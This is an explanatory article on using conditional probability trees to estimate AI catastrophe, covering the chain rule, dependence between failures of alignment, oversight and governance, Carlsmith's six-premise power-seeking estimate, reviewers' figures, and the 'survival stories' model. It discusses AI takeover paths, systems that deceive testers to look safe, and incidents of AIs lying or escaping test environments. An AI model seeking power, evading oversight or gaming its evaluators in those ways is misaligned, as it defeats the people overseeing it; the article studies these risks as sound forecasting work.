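# Conditional probability trees for AI outcomes: multiplying the chances that alignment, oversight and governance fail, and allowing for failures that come together

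## What is a conditional probability tree, and what does it calculate?

A conditional probability tree is a diagram for calculating the probability that several events all happen. The tree starts from a single point and splits at each event into branches, one for each way the event can turn out. Each branch is labeled with its probability, calculated assuming the earlier outcomes on the path have occurred. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that everything on it happens.

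Safety engineers have used diagrams similar to conditional probability trees for more than half a century. Forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) use these trees to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. People in the field call that chance P(doom), though not everyone defines it the same way. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters can't calculate its probability from past cases. They can instead split the catastrophe into smaller events, put a probability on each, and combine them.

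Take three protections against an AI catastrophe:

- Alignment means that an AI system's goals are such that it does not try to cause a catastrophe.
- Oversight means that people, with or without help from AI, can detect and stop a system that would cause one.
- Governance means laws, bans, agreements and enforcement that keep people from building or using dangerous systems.

Suppose that alignment fails with probability 0.4, oversight with 0.3 and governance with 0.5, and that a catastrophe follows only if all three fail. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

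### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

In probability theory, an event is anything that either happens or doesn't, such as "oversight fails" or "a die shows an odd number". *Conditional probability*, a section of an online textbook, illustrates the basic terms with one roll of a die.

The chance of rolling more than two on a fair six-sided die is 4/6, or 2/3. This is a marginal probability, which is the probability of one event with no assumption about any other. The marginal probability of an odd number is 1/2. The chance that the roll is both odd and more than two is a joint probability. It is 1/3, because only 3 and 5 qualify.

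Orloff and Bloom's *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem* describes conditional probability as the answer to how an event's probability changes when we have extra information. Suppose we roll a fair six-sided die and want the probability that it shows more than two, given that the number is odd. The roll must be 1, 3 or 5, and two of those are more than two, so the conditional probability is 2/3. The general formula is P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Here A is an odd roll and B is a roll of more than two, so the formula gives 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is also 2/3.

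The chance that a die roll is more than two is 2/3, and it is still 2/3 after we learn that the roll is odd. Two events are independent when, as here, learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Changing "more than two" to "more than three" is enough to remove the independence. The chance of rolling more than three is 1/2, but it falls to 1/3 when we learn that the roll is odd, because 5 is the only one of the three odd numbers that is high enough.

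The 0.3 for oversight is a marginal probability, an average over worlds where alignment holds and worlds where it fails. Suppose a system with bad goals has reason to hide them, so that oversight fails with probability 0.6 if alignment has failed but only 0.1 if alignment holds. If alignment fails with probability 0.4, the average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. A forecaster who estimates the 0.3 correctly would still be wrong to use it on a path where alignment has already failed, because the probability there is 0.6.

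### The chain rule and the naive product

Mathematicians call the rule for combining events the chain rule. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds for any three events at all, as long as A and B can happen together (otherwise "given A and B" has no meaning). To see why, replace each conditional probability with the ratio that defines it:

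P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]

In the product, P(A) and then P(A and B) cancel, leaving P(A and B and C). This works however the events are related and in whatever order they are taken. A forecaster could start with governance and finish with alignment, though most people find it easier to follow the order in which things would happen.

Drawing four aces in a row from a pack of 52 cards is a standard example. The first card is an ace with probability 4/52. If every earlier card was an ace, the second is an ace with probability 3/51, the third with 2/50 and the fourth with 1/49. The product is 1 in 270,725. Each card's marginal probability of being an ace is 4/52, and multiplying four of those gives 1 in 28,561, which is more than nine times too high.

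A naive product is the result of multiplying marginal probabilities as if the events were independent. If they are independent, each conditional probability equals the marginal one, and the chain rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives both the general formula for two events and the shorter one for independent events. If the events are not independent, the naive product can be right only by coincidence. For example, if alignment fails with probability 0.4, and oversight fails with probability 0.3 overall but 0.6 when alignment fails, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while the naive product is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

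Multiplying the separate chances of three events can give the wrong answer even if every pair of them is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the three events are that the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but if both coins land heads, they must match. The chance of all three is therefore 1/4, while multiplying their separate chances gives 1/8.

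Forecasters of AI risk often assume independence anyway. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". In their example, a language model with skills useful for writing malicious software probably also has skills useful for evading detection. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of phishing, where attackers trick people into handing over passwords or access. A simple model gives each attempt the same independent chance of success. Because attackers learn from their failures, this model underestimates the chance of an eventual break-in.

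### Drawing the tree

For the three protections, the tree begins with alignment, which fails on one branch (0.4) and holds on the other (0.6). Each of those branches splits on oversight, with 0.3 for failure and 0.7 for success. Each of the resulting four splits again on governance, at 0.5 either way. That makes eight paths from the root to the tips:

| Alignment | Oversight | Governance | Probability of the path |
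|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | 0.06 |
| fails | fails | holds | 0.06 |
| fails | holds | fails | 0.14 |
| fails | holds | holds | 0.14 |
| holds | fails | fails | 0.09 |
| holds | fails | holds | 0.09 |
| holds | holds | fails | 0.21 |
| holds | holds | holds | 0.21 |

The eight probabilities add up to 1, because exactly one path must occur. The top row is the naive product, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

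The result is a naive product because this tree uses the same 0.3 on both oversight branches and the same 0.5 on all four governance branches. A tree that allowed for dependence could have a different number at every split, which would make seven numbers instead of three. A forecaster who cares only about the top row needs three of those seven: the chance that alignment fails, the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has, and the chance that governance fails given that both have.

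Engineers call a diagram that runs forward like this an event tree. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of the two methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI that starts when a company releases a model capable of very convincing phishing without adequate safeguards. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences miss the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes at the tips range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

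### Does everything have to fail, or is one failure enough?

The forecaster has to decide which rows of the table count as catastrophes, and that decision matters more here than any of the three numbers. If a catastrophe requires every protection to fail, only the top row counts, and the probability of catastrophe is 6%. If one failure is enough, every row except the last counts, and the probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.79, or 79%.

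In a fault tree, these are two kinds of junction, called AND gates and OR gates. *Fault Tree Analysis*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes the AND gate as a model of backup designs, in which every copy must fail before the system does. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs. Writers on AI risk more often speak of conjunctive models, in which all the conditions must hold, and disjunctive models, in which any one is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster can never be more likely than the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, or less likely than the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. With the numbers above, the first answer is at most 0.3 and the second at least 0.5. These limits hold whatever the dependence between the failures, so adjusting for dependence can't correct for choosing the wrong structure.

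The right structure depends a good deal on definitions. As defined above, alignment, oversight and governance are each a layer, meaning a protection that would prevent the catastrophe by itself if it worked. A system won't cause a catastrophe if it doesn't try to, if people can stop it, or if nobody builds it, so all three layers must fail. But if "alignment" meant only that a system does what its owner wants, a perfectly aligned system could do terrible things for a hostile owner, and a failure of governance might be enough on its own.

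Experts disagree about structure as well as numbers. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith (2021), whose argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires six conditions to all hold, with Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions could cause the catastrophe. Sotala also stresses the number of separate routes to disaster. In Barrett and Baum (2017), *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, the top of the fault tree is conjunctive. Six conditions must all be met, including that containment of the AI fails and that human attempts to make its goals safe fail.

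The labels "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" swap when the question is about survival rather than catastrophe. If catastrophe requires every layer to fail, one working layer is enough for survival, whether that is a technical barrier, a ban, harmless goals, or reliable detection and shutdown. That is why *A model based approach to AI existential risk* pairs pessimism with the view that survival is conjunctive and optimism with the view that it is disjunctive.

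Many realistic cases mix the two. Suppose a misaligned system causes a catastrophe unless oversight and governance both work. The first three rows of the table then count as catastrophes, for a total of 26%. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* proposes a different mixture, in which a catastrophe from any particular project to build highly capable AI takes several failures together, but any one of the projects over time could be the one that goes wrong. With ten independent projects, each carrying the 6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 46%. Real projects copy each other's methods, so their independence is doubtful too.

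A small product is therefore not a good reason to stop looking for ways the system could fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) makes a similar point about spacecraft and aircraft, where several likely and nearly harmless events can together cause a disaster that a search for single dramatic failures would miss.

### Why forecasters split the question

Splitting P(doom) into steps makes a forecaster state their assumptions, so other people can check the estimate, which they couldn't do with a single number given on its own. Some of the benefit comes before anyone has estimated a probability. Jackson and colleagues note that building a model shows where evidence is missing and which steps are bottlenecks. Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of their model because they thought many of them were too uncertain, but they still expected it to help people see which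 early events to watch for and where they could intervene.

Numbers make it possible to compare the steps in a tree. Touzet and colleagues value them for identifying the steps where AI raises the risk most, which are the places to work on first. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and a decimal on every branch makes a tree look precise.

The other reason to use a tree is to find where people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI and looked for the points where their reasoning diverged. Across 7,477 disagreeing pairs, causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, and forecasts another 25.7%. A branch of a tree can isolate either kind of claim, and Carlsmith gives the hope of "productive disagreement" as a reason for offering numbers.

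Two forecasters can reach the same total while disagreeing about the branches. If one puts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three branches of the all-fail path, and another puts 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, both arrive at 6%. But the second thinks alignment is half as likely to fail, and that oversight is twice as likely to fail once alignment has.

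## How is an estimate built from the steps that lead to catastrophe?

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He assigned a probability to each step on a path to that catastrophe.

The path starts with what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, based on a reasonably accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

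### Six premises and their product

In plain words, the premises are:

1. Timelines: by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
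5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the premises before it. Multiplying the first two gives 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, multiplying that by 0.40 gives 0.208, and so on down the table.

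| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that every premise so far holds | Probability that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The result is about 5%. The last column, which is calculated from Carlsmith's numbers but isn't in his report, shows how the other 95% is divided. About half of it is the chance that one of the first two premises fails, because APS systems don't arrive by 2070 or people have no strong reason to build them. Another 31 points are the chance that both premises hold but alignment turns out to be manageable. Only about 15 points are the chance that the first three premises hold but people prevent or contain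 the damage.

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is a conditional probability, which is easy to misread as a marginal one. It is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if misaligned systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. In 2021, his estimate of the overall chance of reaching disempowerment along this path was 5.4%.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He left 20% for weak incentives because collections of specialized systems might do most of the work that people expect to need a planning agent. The alignment premise concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet, and he thought training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot there, although it would be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane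 Katrina and falls very far short of the loss of all human power.

### Where oversight and governance come in

The third premise corresponds roughly to a failure of alignment. Oversight and governance have no premises of their own, and they mainly affect the probabilities of the fourth and fifth.

The fourth premise depends heavily on what Carlsmith calls warning shots, incidents in which people catch weaker systems lying, breaking out of a test environment or getting hold of resources without permission. He expected a good number of these before any trillion-dollar failure, so the premise can come true only if people respond to them inadequately. Regulation and market pressure also make it less likely, since nobody involved wants a mistake that large.

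The fifth premise is about correction, which means noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. This could be as simple as a laboratory shutting down a system that has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Serious incidents could also lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, but also that climate change is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

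The third premise also reflects some oversight and governance. Whether a system seeks power depends partly on how closely people monitor it, and the threat of liability makes a system whose safety is in doubt less attractive to deploy.

This arrangement makes the dependence between failures hard to see. Suppose a system is very good at working out what its testers want. It will look safe enough to deploy (premise 3), it will cause fewer warning incidents (premise 4), and it may behave well for years after deployment, until it is too late to correct (premise 5). Competition between developers also affects more than one premise, because it encourages risky deployment and makes it harder to stop. Carlsmith discusses all of this, and the chain rule handles it correctly if he allowed for it when choosing his 65% and 40%. But a reader can't tell how much it contributed to either number. Carlsmith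 writes that the probability of the fourth premise "goes up a lot" once the second and third are true, but he gives no figure for what it would be otherwise.

Multiplying the fourth and fifth numbers gives 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. That is the chance, given the first three premises, that misaligned systems do enormous harm and nobody stops them in time. Imagine dividing this 0.26 into a failure of oversight and a failure of governance, with invented numbers:

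- The two failures could be independent, with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.5.
- Each could have a probability of only 0.3, but with governance failing 87% of the time when oversight does.

Both cases give 0.26. In the first, governance prevents catastrophe half the time when oversight fails, and in the second, only about one time in eight. Anyone deciding how much to rely on governance as a backup would want to know which is closer to the truth.

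In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and "capability restraint", which means slowing or stopping AI development. The main argument for restraint is that safety research takes time, so a failure of governance makes a failure of alignment more likely. In the 2021 chain, that effect has to be included in the 40% for alignment difficulty, which comes before most of the governance steps.

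### How much the total can move

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and thought the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. When he used low-end and high-end values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Multiplication explains much of this range. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points and the last to 100% increases the total from 5% to nearly 13%. Lowering all six by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. A forecaster could easily be wrong by ten points on any of these premises, and someone who is too optimistic about one may well be too optimistic about the others.

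Carlsmith also tried drawing the probabilities at random from ranges. That gave a narrower spread of estimates, but he warned that it missed some correlations. When a program draws each premise's probability separately, a high draw on one tends to offset a low draw on another, which wouldn't happen if the errors all went in the same direction.

In an appendix, he checked whether the form of the argument was affecting the answer. A shorter version has only three premises:

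- APS systems become possible by 2070 (65%).
- Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35%).
- Misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

These multiply to 4.55%, or about 5% again. Another version states the three premises in reverse, as ways for things to go well. The first is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become possible. If they do, there is a 65% chance that alignment isn't so difficult, and if it is, an 80% chance that no catastrophic disempowerment follows. Any one of these is enough for safety, so the probabilities along the safe paths add up:

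0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545

That is about 95%, which matches. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

The totals for the two catastrophe versions are slightly inconsistent. The shorter version has no premise about incentives, so it covers everything in the longer one and more, and its total should be at least as high. It is 4.55%, while the longer version's is 5.14%. Both round to 5%, and Carlsmith himself said that small differences were noise, but the inconsistency is a good reason not to read anything into the second digit.

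### From 5% to double digits

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't publish new probabilities for the six premises.

Carlsmith explained in a 2023 essay why 5% had come to seem too low. He had put 65% on APS systems being possible by 2070, and 5% divided by 65% is about 8%. This implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be fine. When he imagined being in that position, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If the 65% is unchanged, a total above 10% means a risk of more than 15% once such systems are possible.

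The latest figure comes from November 2025, when Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises.

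The original numbers are Carlsmith's estimates from April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The first two, for timelines and incentives, are the most out of date. Carlsmith notes that companies are now aiming to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Setting those two numbers to 100% and keeping the other four raises the total to 9.9%, nearly twice the original, without assuming more pessimism about alignment or correction.

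### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers. (It later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-range questions.) Ten of the twelve gave directly comparable numbers for Carlsmith's premises, including the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table lists them in order of their overall estimates, alongside Carlsmith's 2021 numbers.

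| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
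| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

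The other two were at opposite extremes. Nate Soares, who thought the whole argument should have a different structure, put the probability above 77%, while an anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, possibly after misreading the last premise. The median of all twelve is a little under 3%, but the answers are too far apart for it to represent much of a consensus.

Thorstad, a philosopher, put the probability at about one in five million. Nearly all of the gap between that and Carlsmith's 5% comes from two premises. Thorstad's probability is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later called one in five million "too generous".

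No single premise accounts for the spread among the others in the table. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, more than 100 times Garfinkel's total. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic on all six premises, but by no more than a factor of five on any one. We would expect this pattern if a few underlying beliefs each affected several answers. Kokotajlo suggested one such belief, saying that a lot of the optimism depends on getting suitable warning shots, or goes along with expecting them. Nanda thought that warning shots should be a separate variable in the argument.

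Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 (10%) but that high-impact failures were almost certain if the first three premises held (95%). The engineer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%, the second being low because they expected people to respond to warnings and so prevent the worst failures. News that APS systems had arrived would multiply Wallace's estimate by ten but barely change the engineer's.

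Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's answers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah reported an overall estimate of 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding that the number for high-impact failures had been too low. The remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate was mainly because Shah was more optimistic about possible remedies.

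### Why the result is usually a lower bound

The chain rule gives the probability that all six premises are true. Usually a forecaster wants the probability of a catastrophe by any route, which has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all six premises true) + P(catastrophe and at least one premise false)

The chain calculates only the first part. The second can't be negative, so the answer is a lower bound on the total.

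Carlsmith acknowledges that catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps doesn't. Someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, even though it didn't look attractive to use. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He thought these cases would add a percentage point or two to his 5%. He also didn't count catastrophes in which people use AI to do terrible things, or in which misaligned systems cause a disaster without seeking power, so his total is even further below a general P(doom).

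Other reviewers made larger adjustments. Lifland got 30% from the six premises but predicted 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is 21 percentage points above the product of the six numbers. Other routes to catastrophe may not explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo also distrusted arguments with many stages and gave some weight to the views of other pessimists.

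Defining the steps more precisely makes them easier to judge, but the chain is then likely to leave out more of the ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, a premise that requires "more than $1 trillion of damage" excludes a takeover that does little damage before it succeeds.

The product, 5%, is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and Thorstad thinks several of them are far too high.

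Lifland also worried that readers going through the steps tend to ask whether some particular system, or group of systems, will disempower humanity. Stopping one system isn't enough if another developer can deploy a dangerous one later, so lasting safety requires a world in which nobody deploys one. Carlsmith agreed that this was important and that the report could have emphasized it more. But he didn't want to estimate the chance of a good future instead, because that estimate would also have to cover human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

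## How is an estimate built from the layers that could prevent catastrophe?

Carlsmith estimated the chance of one path to catastrophe and didn't try to estimate the chance of a good future. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list the ways humanity could survive AI, estimate the chance that each one fails, and multiply those chances together.

Their starting point is an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The authors describe two ways for each premise to be false, which gives four "survival stories":

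- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any extremely powerful system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

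Cultural plateau is a narrow kind of governance, because it covers bans on building dangerous systems but not rules about using them. Technical plateau has no counterpart in the invented example. If there were a 10% chance that nobody can build dangerous systems, and the other three numbers applied only when somebody can, the 6% would fall to 5.4%.

The authors call this a Swiss cheese model, after a common picture of accident prevention in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. An accident happens only when the holes line up, so one working layer is enough to prevent it.

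"Destroyed" covers three outcomes: humanity dies out, its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith's last two premises could include such a world. Carlsmith's estimate also stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, so their totals can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

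### The main challenge to each layer

A technical plateau would have to last for millennia to prevent catastrophe. AI systems may soon help to improve AI systems, with each improvement speeding up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of systems about as capable as people could be a threat if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. Skeptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan without a new design, or that developers will run out of human-written training data. Cappelen and colleagues think these objections may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years.

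A ban requires governments and companies to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, to give up large rewards, and to trust their rivals to do the same. Each developer keeps the rewards of going ahead, while everyone shares the risk. A serious accident might change this. Examples include the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the effect of nuclear accidents on reactor building. But car crashes kill more than a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars. None of the successful precedents has lasted anything like a thousand years.

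On this definition, an AI system can be aligned without being good if it is merely indifferent to humans, for instance because it cares only about obscure mathematics. But companies want AI workers that will promote their interests against those of other people. Systems with all sorts of goals will also compete with humans for resources and may resist human control. If a powerful system turned out to be harmlessly indifferent, its developers would probably go back and build something more useful.

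In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation-states also pursue power and favor some people over others, but that alone isn't a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Wanting some power also doesn't mean wanting more regardless of the consequences. Svarc argues that anyone predicting destruction would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity. In a December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, which may not be true of humans and superintelligent AI. They also said that they had meant to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail.

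Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. A human supervisor can miss something, and a shutdown switch can break. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously in any one year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 years would be about 95%. Keeping it to 5% would require an annual risk of about 1 in 58,000. The chance of disaster would be lower if the years were correlated, because oversight that has worked for a century is probably better than average. AI systems could help make AI safer, but the authors expect periods in which new capabilities get ahead of the safety methods, and one such period might be enough for a disaster.

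### Do the challenges overlap?

Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four layers "structurally independent", but they later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. The fallible checks that weaken oversight also make it hard to ensure that a system is aligned, and a system in conflict with humanity is harder to control.

The overlap seems to go further, because pressure to build more capable and more useful systems is part of the paper's argument against three of the layers. This pressure makes a ban harder to agree on, leads developers to replace indifferent systems, and encourages them to keep making safe systems more powerful until those systems are no longer safe. The paper also describes a case in which preventing an accident prevents a ban.

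As with Carlsmith's premises, the multiplication is still correct if the forecaster allows for the overlap when choosing the later probabilities. Someone who knows that a monitoring method catches 90% of problems in today's mostly cooperative systems can't put 90% in the last line of the calculation, because that line is about extremely powerful systems whose goals have already turned out badly.

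### Five profiles and their totals

The formula is the chain rule with four events:

P(humanity destroyed) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

The paper compares the four layers to biased coins that humanity tosses one at a time. Humanity survives if one lands heads, which ends the tossing, and is destroyed if all four land tails.

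This avoids some awkward questions about classification. For example, humanity might ban a kind of AI that was impossible to build anyway, and it isn't obvious which plateau should then count as the reason humanity survived. The paper compares this to a castaway whom either of two boat companies might rescue. If both send boats, it doesn't matter which company counts as the rescuer. To calculate the castaway's chances, we need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't.

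The paper illustrates the formula with five imaginary forecasters. Each layer's percentage is the chance that the layer works if the layers above it have failed.

| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
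| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

To work out the alignment fan's total, turn each chance of success into a chance of failure and multiply: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%. (The caption of the authors' own table multiplies the chances of success, which would give 0.4%. Their text and their results use the chances of failure, which is correct.)

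The same column shows how much each layer adds to the alignment fan's estimated chance of survival. Technical plateau adds 10 percentage points, and cultural plateau adds 18, which is 20% of the remaining 90. Alignment adds 36 and oversight 14.4, leaving a 21.6% chance of destruction. This forecaster gives alignment an even chance of succeeding if neither plateau occurs, but alignment accounts for survival in only 36% of all futures because a plateau already prevents catastrophe in 28%.

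Two figures in the paper's discussion of these profiles are wrong, in both the published version and the preprint. One is the chance of destruction for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives every layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. The paper gives a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32. The upper figure is correct, since 0.95 to the fourth power is 0.81. Getting down to 24% would require a fifth layer.

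The other error is in the comparison between the strong optimist and the pessimist. The optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of success. According to the paper, this makes the optimist's overall chance of survival 6,561 times higher. That is impossible, because the pessimist's chance of survival is already 34.39%. The optimist's is 99.99%, a little less than three times as high. The ratio of 6,561 is between their chances of destruction, 65.61% and 0.01%. (A forecaster who takes both profiles seriously should average their totals, not their separate layers.)

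### The argument for at least 5%

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. Keeping the total chance of destruction at or below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds, because a 25% chance that both fail gives 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. They regard this as a strong commitment, given the challenges to both.

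It may be less strong than it sounds. Two layers that each have an even chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, provide 75% between them, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. And with four layers, a forecaster doesn't need to be anything like the strong optimist to get below 5%. Giving each layer a 53% chance of success is enough:

| Chance that each layer works, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
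|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 53% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 2.6% |

So the 5% conclusion depends on the challenges being serious enough to keep the chance of success at about 50% or lower for most of the layers. Someone who agreed with Svarc might start with the moderate optimist's numbers but raise alignment's chance of success to 80%, which would lower the total risk from 6.25% to 2.5%.

Dependence between the failures strengthens the paper's case because it raises the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose again that the plateaus have an 80% chance of success and that alignment has a 50% chance if they fail. If oversight also works half the time, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If oversight works only 20% of the time against systems that are already misaligned, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. The 80% for the plateaus is also generous over thousands of years, since a forecaster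 could be confident that nobody will build such systems this century and much less confident about the next thirty centuries.

### An upper bound from survival, a lower bound from destruction

Even if all four probabilities are right, their product may be too high an estimate of the chance of destruction. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this objection in the commentary *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025). The product is the chance that all four survival stories fail, but humanity might survive in some way that isn't on the list, so the product is an upper bound on the chance of destruction.

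A chain of steps like Carlsmith's has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe and so gives a lower bound.

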